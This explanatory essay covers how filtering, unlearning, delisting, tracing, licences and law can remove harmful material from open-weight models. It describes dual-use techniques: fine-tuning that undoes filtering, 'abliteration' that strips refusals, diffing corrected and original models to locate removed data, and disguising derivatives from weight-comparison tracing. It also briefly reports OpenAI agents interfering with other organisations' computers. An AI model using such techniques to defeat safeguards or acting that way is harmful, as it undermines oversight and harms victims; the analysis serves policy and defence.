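Filtering works less well when a harmful ability combines things that are common in harmless data. Child-safety organisations have recommended removing pictures of children from datasets that contain adult sexual content, so that a model can't combine the two. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested how much protection this gives. They could not lawfully or ethically try to generate abuse images, so they used images of a child wearing glasses as a harmless substitute.

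Creţu and colleagues first compared more than 20 automatic ways of finding pictures of children. The best found about 94% of them but also flagged 35% of the pictures without children. In a dataset of billions, the 6% it missed would amount to millions of pictures. They then trained image models with and without the filtering. Filtering made the substitute picture harder to get, but at most 12 prompts were enough to produce one with high probability. After fine-tuning on pictures of children, the filtered models needed about as many prompts as the unfiltered one. Fine-tuning could succeed even when the original filtering had been perfect.

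Creţu and colleagues conclude that current methods of filtering out children's pictures give limited protection to hosted models and none to open-weight models. Filtering also affects ordinary users, since the filtered models were worse at drawing playgrounds and mothers. Glasses are an imperfect substitute for abusive content, and the models were trained on far less data than commercial ones. But larger datasets would probably make filtering less effective, because more pictures of children would get past the filter.

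The contrast with biology is not very surprising, because knowledge of how to modify a virus is specialised and an attacker may struggle to gather good material on it. In this case a model needs to learn only what children look like, and ordinary pictures of children are easy to find.

Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can limit a model's hacking ability, because attacking and defending computers require such similar skills. A model may also be able to work out much of hacking from general programming knowledge. A developer could remove much more material about software, but few people would want to use the resulting model.

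### The old file remains

Even if a developer solves all these problems and produces a model exactly like one that never saw the forget set, that model is a new file, and everyone who downloaded the old one can still use it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that the fix helps only if downstream developers choose to adopt it (see "What does a recall achieve once copies have spread?").

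Publishing a corrected version can even help people find the removed material in the original. Banaei and colleagues detected documents in a model's training data by using a comparison model that outsiders normally lack, and the corrected version gives outsiders one. Most passages will be about equally probable under both versions, so a passage that is far less probable under the corrected version is likely to be something the developer wanted to remove. If the developer used a method like RMU, the comparison may hardly be necessary, because people can identify the removed subject when the model writes gibberish about one virus and sensibly about all the others.

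A model developer could disguise the correction, as LAION disguised its deletions, by combining it with a larger update so that the two versions differ in many unrelated ways. Retraining from scratch on a revised dataset would disguise it more thoroughly than a small adjustment to the old weights, but would cost much more.

How much this matters depends on the material. If it is a leaked key, the developer should wait until the issuer has cancelled it before publishing a corrected model. If it is a medical record, the correction makes new users less likely to come across it by accident, but may also help someone looking for it in the old file. Unlearning the material before the first release avoids this problem, because outsiders have no earlier version to compare with the corrected one.

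## What does a recall achieve once copies have spread?

A corrected model protects only the people who switch to it. Carmakers have a similar problem when they find a fault in cars they have already sold, and they respond with a recall, an effort to retrieve, replace or disable a product that customers already have. An AI developer can do part of this by no longer distributing the model and offering a better one. This reduces the number of new copies, but the developer usually can't find the people who already have a copy or make them replace or delete it.

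### How a car recall works

In the United States, a carmaker that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road-safety regulator. Dealers may not sell new cars with the defect until it is fixed. The carmaker looks up the owners in registration records, writes to them within 60 days of its report, and offers a free repair. It reports the number of cars repaired to NHTSA every quarter for two years, then annually for three more.

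NHTSA's *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) gives the formula for measuring the result:

completion rate = cars repaired ÷ (cars recalled − cars exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise out of reach).

In a 2020 recall of about 3,000 vehicles, Fiat Chrysler repaired 86% of those it could still reach. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association, puts the average completion rate at 75% for passenger vehicles and 44% for those five to ten years old. The rates in NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* for 2025, measured after two years of reports, range from 0% to 100%.

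Most of these owners had received a letter, the repair was free, and their own safety was at stake. A model developer has only one of these advantages, the free repair.

### The same steps applied to a model

Suppose OpenAI discovered that the training data of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b contained medical records, and decided to recall the model. It could remove the model from its own download page within minutes, but other sites could keep offering it because the model's Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone republish it.

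OpenAI could not trace most of the people who have copies, because there is no registry of model owners as there is for cars. Some developers ask for a name and an email address before a download, which gives them a mailing list, but it leaves out everyone who got the model from a colleague, a mirror or a derivative.

The remedy would be a free corrected model, but a company that had fine-tuned the old one would have to repeat that work and test the result. Some companies might put this off indefinitely because the risk would fall on patients, whereas drivers with faulty brakes have a strong personal reason to get them repaired.

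OpenAI could not measure completion either, because it would not know how many copies were in use or how many people had replaced theirs. Download counts are a poor substitute. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the models on Hugging Face, replaced the site's raw counts with a more precise measure and found 1.7 billion unique downloads across more than two million models. Even unique downloads don't show how many copies are in use, because one company may download a file once and install it on a thousand machines, while another may download it and never run it.

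OpenAI had a much easier task in April 2025, when it withdrew a faulty update to its hosted model GPT-4o. It began restoring the earlier version three days after releasing the update and finished about a day later. ChatGPT's users did not have to do anything or even know about the problem, so the completion rate was effectively 100%. OpenAI cannot do the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, because it has no access to the computers that hold them.

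Some cars now resemble hosted models in this respect, because they stay in contact with their manufacturer after the sale. NHTSA officials told GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, that manufacturers can repair a growing number of recalled vehicles by sending them new software over the air.

### What a developer can still do

The nearest equivalent to a recall for an open-weight model is to replace the default file, which people get when they request the model by name from a download site. Many programs fetch a model this way when someone installs them on a new machine, so if the developer puts a corrected file under the old name, new installations receive it without anyone having to read a notice. But careful companies often set their software to use one exact version, so that an unexpected change can't break their product, and they will keep using the old file. Hugging Face also keeps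 earlier versions in a page's history unless the developer deletes them.

Delisting a model, which means removing it from a download site, causes installations that download it from that site to fail. This at least prompts an engineer to find out why. Delisting works better if the developer removes the weights but leaves the page up, with a notice at the top of the model card (the description that accompanies a model). The notice can explain what was in the training data and which version to use instead. If the page disappears, the engineer will probably look for a copy elsewhere.

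A developer can also stop hosting the model and ask other hosting companies to do the same. This is most useful for very large models. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) lists the full version of a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai at 1,508 gigabytes, and the most heavily compressed version, which works noticeably worse, at 217. Few people own a computer that can run the model, so most users probably reach it through a hosting company, and each company can replace it for all its customers at once. Ending hosted service would do much less about an image model like Stable Diffusion 1.5, which runs on an ordinary gaming computer.

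### Finding the derivatives

None of these steps changes a derivative, so the developer also has to find the derivatives and persuade their makers to rebuild or withdraw them. The simplest way to find them is through Hugging Face, which lets the maker of a derivative name its parent model on the page. This gives the developer a list of people to contact, but the list depends on makers naming the parent accurately, and someone who expects a removal has good reason to leave it out.

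Hash matching is almost certain to find exact copies, even renamed ones, and it takes a site little extra work because the site already has a hash for every large file. Searching a whole site is also practical. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) describes a security researcher's malware scan of all 3.27 million models that were public on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. The scan found five infected models, which had been downloaded 2,428 times, and Hugging Face disabled them. One copy was still available on another site, Ollama. However, hash matching misses converted copies, as with Stable Diffusion.

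When a file has been altered, researchers can compare its weights with those of the original model. Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately have very different weights, while a fine-tuned model's weights usually stay close to those of its parent. Casper and colleagues report that researchers have used such comparisons to reconstruct family trees of models from the weights alone, and have developed statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently. Someone who expects such a check can defeat a simple comparison by reordering a model's internal units without changing its outputs, though some of the tests allow for this.

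A developer can prepare to trace copies by adding a watermark, a hidden signal that identifies the model, but must do so before release. Some watermarks affect only how a program chooses words from the model's predictions, and a user can switch them off by using a different program. Others are in the weights, either as a slight pattern in the numbers or as an unusual response to a secret prompt. These are harder to remove, but a stronger signal is easier to notice, and Casper and colleagues say that balancing strength and concealment remains difficult.

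Tracing is reliable for exact copies, fairly promising for ordinary derivatives whose makers aren't trying to hide their origin, and doubtful for the rest. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) still listed identifying which model another was fine-tuned from as an open problem. Every method also needs access to the suspect model or its outputs, so none can find a copy on a private computer.

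### How removed models come back

In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced a ban on models made to imitate real people, which people had used to make sexual images without consent. It then deleted at least 50,000 of them, but more than 5,000 reappeared on Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users organised an archive on the chat service Discord as soon as they expected the ban, and shared a program for moving models to Hugging Face in batches.

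The archivists gave the copies dull names such as "Test model" so that nobody could find them on Hugging Face by searching for a celebrity. They also built a separate website where visitors could enter a model's old name, address or hash and get a link to the copy. This restored much of the convenience that the ban had removed. The reporter used the same website to look up deleted models from a list obtained from two researchers at the University of Zurich.

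A site with the same list of hashes could have blocked these uploads automatically, because they were exact copies. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of the models stayed up on Hugging Face for nearly five months despite several requests to remove them.

The copies found on Hugging Face amounted to about a tenth of the models Civitai had deleted. Other copies may be elsewhere, and the archivists were still working, but for many of the models it seems nobody had posted a copy.

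Some people now use torrents to archive models before anyone removes them. In a torrent, users download pieces of a file from one another's computers, so no central host can delete it. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* advertises copies of models from Hugging Face that "can never be taken down", and counts more than 669,000 models as eligible. LibreAGI, a smaller service, admits members only by invitation or approved application. According to the Korean article *LibreAGI* (2026), 23 of its 33 entries at the end of November 2026 were models altered to remove their refusals. Every original page its catalogue pointed to was still on Hugging Face. The service gives members four times the usual credit for sharing a model when it has only one copy.

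That reward exists because a torrent works only while someone with a complete copy, known as a seeder, keeps a computer online. Most of the popular models on Pirate Face's front page had between one and nine seeders, and one of them, a 765-gigabyte DeepSeek model, had only one. Another listing site, llama.garden, has a button for reporting that a torrent has no seeders. The archives are less permanent than advertised, and an unpopular model could become hard to find once its main page is gone. A developer can't rely on this, though, because one person with a copy on an old hard disk can put the model back at any time.

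### Hugging Face's uneven removals

A developer that wants a model or its derivatives delisted depends heavily on Hugging Face, which had more than three million models and 18 million users by September 2026, according to Jensen Huang's *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026). Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, announced there that the chipmaker had agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion and would keep the site open to every developer's models. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the companies expected to complete the deal in the first half of 2027, so Nvidia does not yet own the site.

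Hugging Face's recent decisions have been hard to predict. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in early October it took down a derivative of GLM-5.3 with "abliterated for offensive cyber" in its name. Abliteration removes the internal feature that makes a model refuse requests. The same maker's other abliterated version of GLM-5.3 stayed up, behind a page of conditions, along with an unrestricted version of another model, Kimi K3.1. So did a different maker's GLM-5.3 derivative, described on its page as built for offensive cybersecurity. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed only the first derivative.

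Its policy prohibits models designed to break into systems or write malicious code. Removing a model's refusals does not necessarily mean it was designed for either, and security researchers often need a model that will discuss attacks. In July the site hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards, so reviewing each one by hand would take a lot of work. However, a model advertised for attacks also stayed up, and these difficulties do not explain why.

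Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, would rather have the law regulate applications, where the harm happens, than model weights. The Next Web calls this argument self-serving but clear. The argument works for his example of a hiring tool, whose operator employment law already covers, but less well for someone who runs a model privately, because the authorities may not learn of that person until after the harm.

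### New downloads and existing copies

Delisting can reduce only new downloads. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that a million copies exist when the developer learns of the problem, that people make 100,000 more each month, and that delisting halves this rate, roughly the drop that followed the removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5. These would be the totals one year after the discovery:

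| When the developer delists the model | Copies made before the discovery | Copies made in the following year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1,000,000 | 1,200,000 | 2,200,000 |
| After eight months | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| At once | 1,000,000 | 600,000 | 1,600,000 |

Prompt delisting prevents 600,000 copies, and delisting after eight months prevents 200,000. Every row includes the same first million copies. A public notice that persuaded 5% of the people holding those copies to delete them would remove 50,000, as many as delisting prevents in one month.

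The effect on harm could be larger or smaller than these totals suggest, depending on how early the people most likely to misuse the model download it. If they were among the first, preventing later copies does little to reduce harm, but prompt delisting could prevent a good deal of it if many of them have not yet heard of the model.

### Whether delisting is worth the trouble

Kamachee and colleagues argue that obstacles reduce harm even when people can get round them. They reject what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, that caution by one company is pointless when similar models are already in circulation. They say many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers, who may give up if the tools are hard to find. They also think removing a model from prominent sites keeps its misuse from seeming normal and makes it easier to write laws against people who deliberately get round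 a safeguard.

Their main evidence for delisting comes from piracy. People can always find pirated films with enough effort, yet one cited study found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%. The comparison somewhat overstates how well delisting would work for models, because someone who pirates films has to search again for each new film, while someone who wants a model has to find it only once and can then use it for years. But people do come back for newer and better models, so a site that enforces its rules consistently would get in their way again.

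Kamachee and colleagues also compare two generations of Stable Diffusion. Anyone could have fine-tuned the filtered version 2.0 to make explicit pictures, but few people seem to have done so. Searches on Civitai for three explicit terms found more than 179,000 images made with the 1.x versions and 128 made with the 2.x versions. This is good evidence that people choose the model that takes the least effort. But the easier model was still available, so the comparison can't show how many people would have given up without it.

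The case against delisting is that casual users don't do the most serious harm. Casper cites the Internet Watch Foundation's observation that offenders prefer open models for making abuse images because they can work offline, on their own devices, with little chance of detection. These offenders already have copies and share them with one another, so only one member of a group has to know how to find or repair a model. The Civitai archive worked similarly, with a few volunteers doing the difficult part and everyone else using their website.

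A modified model that has been removed is also easy to recreate while the original is available. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann told Stokel-Walker about Heretic, his tool for removing a model's refusals. Anyone can apply it to an original model from a mainstream developer. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals can do this themselves, but he sees a difference between that and offering the finished product to everyone on the largest site.

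Both sides may be right about different material. Delisting a model that makes sexual deepfakes seems worthwhile even if most existing users carry on, because each casual user who gives up means fewer victims. It also seems worthwhile for a model that sometimes prints people's medical details, since fewer businesses will adopt it and fewer strangers will come across the details by accident. If a model contains a method for making a pathogen, a single determined user could do most of the damage, so halving downloads gives little protection. Delisting hardly matters for a leaked key, because the issuer can cancel it.

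Delisting takes the developer very little effort, though it may inconvenience honest users, including researchers who need the old version to check earlier results. The developer can give these users access on request. Delisting should not replace the other responses, particularly the warnings to people who already have the model.

### Licences that claim a power to end use

Some licences reserve the developer's right to restrict or update a model remotely, but an ordinary weights file cannot receive updates or commands. Stable Diffusion 1.5 came with CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, one of a family of licences that allow wide use of a model but forbid certain harmful purposes. It reserves the right to restrict use that breaks its terms, "remotely or otherwise", and to update the model electronically. It also requires users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version. Users therefore have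 a legal duty that the developer cannot enforce remotely, and they have no corrected version to switch to unless the developer publishes one.

Meta's licence for its Llama 3 models lets the company end the agreement with a user who breaks it, and the user must then stop using the model and delete it. If Meta found a problem in its own training data, this clause would give it no ground for ending the licence of a user who had followed the rules.

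The licence for GLM-5.3 is close to the very permissive MIT licence, with one unusual condition. According to KIberblick, companies that sell access to models and have annual revenue above $10 billion must pass a safety review by Z.ai before using the model commercially. Z.ai decides what the review covers. The condition gives Z.ai some influence over the largest hosting companies before they start, but none over smaller companies or people running the model at home. As KIberblick describes it, the licence does not let Z.ai end ordinary use. The Apache licence on gpt-oss-120b protects users further by making the copyright permission irrevocable for anyone who keeps to its terms.

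Kamachee and colleagues call usage terms "effectively unenforceable" for open-weight models. That is true for anonymous users, because a developer can't sue people it can't identify, but a large company with a legal department would probably obey a valid demand to stop using a model. Whether copyright protects weights at all is unsettled, since a computer produces them. If it doesn't, a licence may bind only the people who agreed to it.

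Copies of a model can also be distributed under different licence terms from the original. LibreAGI's catalogue lists four compressed versions of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next under the Apache licence, although the parent model's licence applies according to their original pages. Someone who downloaded one from LibreAGI might honestly believe they had no further obligations. Courts and regulators may have powers that a licence doesn't provide (see "What can courts and regulators order?").

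### Weights that need permission to run

A developer could instead make the model technically unable to run without its permission. Casper and colleagues review three ways of doing this.

In split deployment, the developer publishes most of the model's layers and keeps the rest on its own server. The user's computer does part of the computation and sends the intermediate results to the server, which completes it. If the developer finds a problem, it can switch off or replace the layers on its server. The exchange repeats for every token, which slows the model. Users may also be able to reconstruct the missing layers, or train substitutes from the server's answers. This is easy when the hidden part is small, but researchers don't yet know how much harder it becomes as a larger share of a big model is hidden.

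Hardware locking ties the model to particular secure chips, which check that they have permission to run it. If that permission expired regularly, the developer could revoke it by not renewing it. But everyone would need suitable chips, which many smaller organisations could not afford, and Casper and colleagues doubt that the method would be useful outside special cases.

The third way relies on homomorphic encryption, a technique for calculating with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The developer publishes the weights in encrypted form and keeps the only means of encrypting inputs to work with them, so every user has to go through the developer's service, which can refuse. Current systems can handle models with tens of millions of weights, but GLM-5.3 has about 753 billion.

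All three methods let the developer revoke a model after release. Because users can't run the whole model independently, Casper and colleagues do not count models released this way as open-weight in the usual sense. People choose open weights partly so that they can run a model without anyone's permission. A hospital can keep patients' records on a machine with no outside connection, and a researcher can repeat an experiment years later, even if the developer has gone out of business. Both would lose these abilities if they needed the developer's permission to run the model. Users would also have to trust the developer not to use its power for other purposes, such as raising the price or cutting off a competitor.

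Casper and colleagues suggest these methods for a trial period before a full release. A developer could first offer a hosted version, then let people fine-tune it on the developer's servers, and then publish some of the layers. If testers found leaked records or signs of planted behaviour during the trial, the developer could still correct the model for everyone. It would lose that ability when it published the complete weights, or earlier if someone extracted or reconstructed the whole model and posted a version anyone could use without permission.

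## What can courts and regulators order?

A developer can enforce a licence only against people it can identify. Courts and regulators have stronger powers. They can order a company to delete a model, stop supplying it or pay a fine, and a company with money to lose will usually obey. Most of these orders bind only the developer and the people working with it, so they don't cover copies held by anyone else. A few laws apply to everyone who has a copy, but the authorities still have to find those people.

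### Deletion orders by the Federal Trade Commission

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has made several companies delete models they had built with wrongly obtained data. The best-known order, from 2021, concerns Everalbum, whose app, Ever, stored people's photos. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about face recognition, used their photos to develop it, and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum settled without admitting the allegations.

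Under the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, the company had 30 days to delete the photos of users who had left the app, and 90 days to delete any model "developed in whole or in part" with users' face data. It had to confirm each deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. It could keep only what another legal duty required, such as evidence for a lawsuit.

The words "in part" make this a strong remedy, because the FTC did not have to show that a model had memorised anyone's face, which is often impossible to prove. Any use of the photos in training was enough. In earlier settlements, Google paid $170 million over children's data and Facebook paid $5 billion over its privacy controls, but JOLT Digest notes that neither had to give up the models it had developed with the data. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called the Everalbum order an "important course correction".

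The FTC's order against Everalbum bound the company, its successors, its staff and anyone "in active concert or participation" with them who knew about the order. That would include a business partner who hid a copy for the company, but normally not someone who had independently downloaded a copy months earlier. If the developer of an open-weight model received the same order, it would have to delete its own files and download page, but other people's mirrors would stay up.

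The FTC has since made similar orders. In 2022 it required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to delete models built with data that its app had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 it required Ring, which sells home cameras, to delete models derived from customers' videos that its staff should not have been viewing. Its 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid went further by also requiring Rite Aid to tell other companies to delete the face images it had collected and any algorithms those companies had developed from the images. Rite Aid could do this because it knew who its suppliers were, but the developer of a downloadable model has no list of everyone who has a copy.

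It is also uncertain whether the FTC could use this remedy for material found in a web crawl. In all these cases, the company had collected the data from its own customers or shoppers, and the FTC objected to how the company had treated them. A developer who unknowingly copied a medical record from a public website has not broken a promise to the patient, so the FTC would need a different argument, perhaps that releasing the model without checking the data was unfair to the people described in the data.

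### European data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to whoever decides why and how to use personal data, known as the controller. That can include a developer who took the data from the web, even if the people it describes were never the developer's customers. In 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's national authorities, what should happen to a model trained on personal data that the developer had no right to use. The Board answered that December in Opinion 28/2024.

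Much depends on whether the weights count as personal data. The Board treats a model as anonymous only if the chance of getting someone's personal data out of it, by attacking the model directly or by asking it questions, is insignificant, allowing for every method people are reasonably likely to use. This test is harder for an open-weight model to pass than for a hosted one, because anyone with the file can make unlimited attempts and fine-tune the model first. Five months earlier, Hamburg's data protection commissioner had argued that a language model does not store personal data at all, which would mean that a person can object to what a service outputs but can't demand changes to the weights.

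If a developer has broken the law, the national authority can impose a fine, a temporary limit on use, deletion of part or all of the dataset, and finally deletion of the model (Fox Rothschild, 2024). Before ordering the model deleted, the authority has to consider whether that is proportionate and whether the developer could retrain the model instead. CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* lists retraining as something an authority might order. An authority would therefore be very unlikely to order a model deleted over a single patient's record among trillions of words. It would be much more likely to do so for a face-recognition system built mostly from pictures the company had no right to use.

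Under Article 17 of the GDPR, a person can also ask a controller to erase data it has used unlawfully. *Processing Personal Data in the Context of AI Models* notes that an authority can order erasure without such a request, though erasure may be technically complex for a model.

Article 17 also covers copies held by others. A controller that has made the data public must take reasonable steps, considering the available technology and the cost, to tell other controllers that the person wants links and copies erased. This seems to fit open weights quite well, if the weights contain personal data. But the controller only has to pass on the request, so a notice on the model's page and an email to known users might be enough, even if nobody deleted anything.

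The companies that receive the message have their own duties, because each is responsible for how it uses the model. According to Legal 500's *Processing of Personal Data in the Context of Artificial Intelligence Models*, the Board recommends that a company using someone else's model check where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found that the developer broke the law. A public finding against a developer therefore puts every company in Europe that runs the model on notice and makes continued use harder to defend.

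This reaches further than the Everalbum order could have. But the GDPR doesn't cover people who run a model purely for personal or household purposes, or most companies outside Europe that have no European users. A company may also be unaffected if it can show that the model it uses is anonymous. Unlearning might help with this in principle, but the company would have to show that further training doesn't bring the data back.

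### The AI Act's power to recall a model

Under *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model, normally its developer, to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk, or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". General-purpose models can do a wide range of tasks, and they include most large language models. The Article uses the word "request", but if the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

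The power to request measures can apply to weights published for free. Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* reproduces the Act's definition of making a model available, which covers both free and paid supply as long as it is part of a commercial activity. This probably includes a company that gives a model away to attract customers, but probably not a hobbyist who posts a mirror.

The Act defines recall only for AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, and not for the models inside them. Recalling a system means taking any measure *aiming* to return it to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use. If the Commission applies the same meaning to models, a developer could comply by removing its downloads, publishing a warning and asking users to delete their copies, even if most copies stayed in use.

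Harmful training data does not clearly meet the conditions for using the power. The first part of Article 93 mostly enforces paperwork duties: documenting the model, having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from some of these. The second part requires serious concern about a "systemic risk at Union level", which a dangerous biology model might present but a few hundred leaked medical records would not. The third part, on recall, has no condition of its own except that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission could therefore try to recall a model over abuse images in its data, but it would have to defend the decision against a developer who had filed all the required documents. Developers of models released before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply.

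The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a July amendment to the Act, delayed several other rules, but the Commission's updated text marks no change to Article 93. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They went to more than 30 companies, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). The AI Office prefers to begin with technical discussions, and the Commission says its formal powers are for use when those discussions are not enough.

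Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, after several incidents in which OpenAI's agents had interfered with other organisations' computers. By mid-October the Commission was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over such incidents, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). It seems not to have used Article 93 by early December. If it first uses the power against one of these companies, the result will show little about open weights, because both could withdraw a hosted model from their own servers in a day.

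### Why it matters whether weights are a copy

Copyright law could reach many more people if the weights are legally a copy of the works in the training data. Every download would then make another copy, and every hosting site would be distributing copies. A novelist could ask Hugging Face to remove a model, as with a pirated ebook, and sue a company that kept using it. EU law also lets courts order the recall and destruction of goods that infringe copyright. If the weights aren't a copy, any unlawful copying happened when the developer collected the works and trained on them, so the copyright owner's claim is mainly against the developer.

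Courts in Munich and London reached opposite results within a week of each other in November 2025 on whether a model can contain copies of the works it was trained on. In the Munich case, GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German songwriters, showed that ChatGPT would reproduce much of the lyrics of nine German songs in answer to simple requests. The court found the matches too long and too close to be coincidence, and concluded that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics. It held that a work stored as probabilities spread across many numbers is still copied if people can perceive it again with technical help, as they can with a compressed music file. Germany's exception for text and data mining did not protect OpenAI, because it allows copying in order to analyse works, and the models had kept the works themselves.

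In the London case, Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI for training Stable Diffusion on its pictures. It dropped that claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training had happened in Britain. British law also forbids importing or distributing an article that is an infringing copy, and Getty still argued that the model's weights were one. Wilkins (2025) explains in *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others* that the judge accepted that an article can be intangible. A downloaded file could therefore qualify in principle. But she decided that the weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy" (quoted in Sookman, 2025), and that making copies during training did not turn them into one.

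The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the courts had different evidence. The Munich court had lyrics that the model had reproduced nearly word for word, while the London judge had no comparable evidence that Stable Diffusion had stored Getty's photographs. The research on books suggests that one model could count as a copy of some works but not others. Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce nearly all of the first Harry Potter book, so under the Munich reasoning the model would probably be a copy of that book, but it memorized almost none of *Sandman Slim*. An author would therefore need extraction evidence for each work. This evidence is much easier to collect from open weights than from a hosted service.

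Neither ruling is likely to be final. The Munich judgment was a first-instance decision and open to appeal. Getty got permission to appeal the London ruling in December 2025, when a judge said the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" (Tobitt, 2025). It took its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*). Getty argues that an article can be an infringing copy even if it does not contain an actual copy. If the court agrees, a copyright owner might not need to prove memorisation, and distributing many more models in Britain could be unlawful.

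An adviser to the EU's highest court has also suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot gives answers that infringe newspapers' copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. Liability for answers falls most naturally on whoever runs the model. For an open-weight model, that would often be a downstream deployer, who may not know which articles the model has memorised.

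### What Anthropic had to destroy

American courts can order the destruction of infringing copies and of things used to make them. The New York Times has asked for this in its ongoing lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, and its request includes models trained on its articles.

The largest American settlement so far involved Anthropic. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated books and agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*. The settlement, which received final approval in July 2026, required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files and its copies of them, but not to destroy or retrain any model.

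This followed from an earlier ruling in the case. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup had decided that training on books was fair use, a legal exception that allows some copying without permission, but that building a permanent library of pirated books was not. The unlawful copies were therefore the files in the library, all on computers that Anthropic controlled. The settlement does not help an author whose book is in the weights of a model that people have already downloaded.

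### Making possession a crime

A law can make it a crime to possess the model, which avoids having to identify each holder in advance. The British government proposed such an offence in its Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025. Under the bill, a person who makes, adapts, possesses or supplies an AI tool made or adapted for creating CSAM could go to prison for up to five years.

A ban on possession covers private copies, which none of the other powers does well. Police who seize an offender's computer and find a model fine-tuned on abuse images could charge him for having it, even if they found no images. A ban also gives hosting sites a strong reason to remove such models. However, existing copies would still work, and police are unlikely to find one on a computer they have no other reason to search.

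A general model trained on some abuse images would probably not fall under the offence, because the wording depends on what the tool was made for, not on its training data. Runway did not make Stable Diffusion 1.5 for creating CSAM, and the discovery of abuse images in its training data did not change that. A derivative fine-tuned on abuse images would clearly be covered. The difficult cases are in between, such as a model trained on adult pornography and then adopted by offenders. Basing the offence on purpose seems sensible, since otherwise millions of people who had downloaded a popular image generator would have become criminals.

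Older laws against possessing abuse images might apply if a model had memorised one. Gupta (2024), in *LAION and the Challenges of Preventing AI-Generated CSAM*, thinks they probably don't in the United States, because weights are not a "visual depiction". But the American definition of that term includes stored data that can be converted into a visual image, and British law has a similar provision. A prosecutor could argue, much as GEMA did about lyrics, that the weights are such data if the model can reproduce a particular picture. The prosecutor would have to prove that it can, and the obvious way to do that is to generate an illegal image.

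Gupta wants Congress to outlaw models trained primarily to make CSAM. He points out that a law covering only models trained on real abuse images would leave a loophole. Someone could use such a model to produce synthetic images and then train a second model on those. The second model would be just as dangerous, although it was never trained on a real abuse image. The British bill avoids this problem because it applies according to a model's purpose.

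Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has banned companies from supplying an AI system intended to generate CSAM. The ban also covers a system made for other purposes if CSAM is a foreseeable and reproducible output, users can get it without "significant technical modification", and the system lacks adequate safeguards. The regulation also bans using any AI system to make CSAM, but it does not ban merely having a system that can.

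The second part of the ban could affect open image models. A safety filter that users can switch off by deleting a line of code would be a weak defence because, under the regulation, safeguards should withstand foreseeable attempts to bypass them without major changes. The regulation also lists data cleaning as a possible safeguard. However, a developer's duties after learning of misuse depend partly on how it released the system. The regulation gives open-source release as an example, apparently because the developer can't correct every copy. A weights file released without software may also count as a model rather than a system, and so fall outside the ban. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) adds that companies can still export systems that the EU has banned.

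### Whether liability discourages developers from looking

Each of these laws could discourage developers from searching their training data. A developer who searches may find something that forces it to delete its model, while one who never looks may never be held responsible. Under the wording of the Everalbum order, one set of wrongly obtained photos was enough to require the deletion of a whole model.

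The problem is worst for abuse images. American law generally punishes only people who know they possess such material, so a developer with a hundred illegal pictures among five billion commits no crime until a search finds them. Online services must report abuse images once they know about them, but the same law does not require them to search. Someone who promptly destroys or reports the images has a defence, but only if they had fewer than three. A developer who had downloaded everything on LAION's list could easily have had hundreds.

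In practice, a prosecutor has little reason to charge a company that finds illegal images and reports them the same day. But the company's lawyers may advise against searching, particularly if it is small and the search is optional. A few such decisions can leave known abuse images in widely used datasets.

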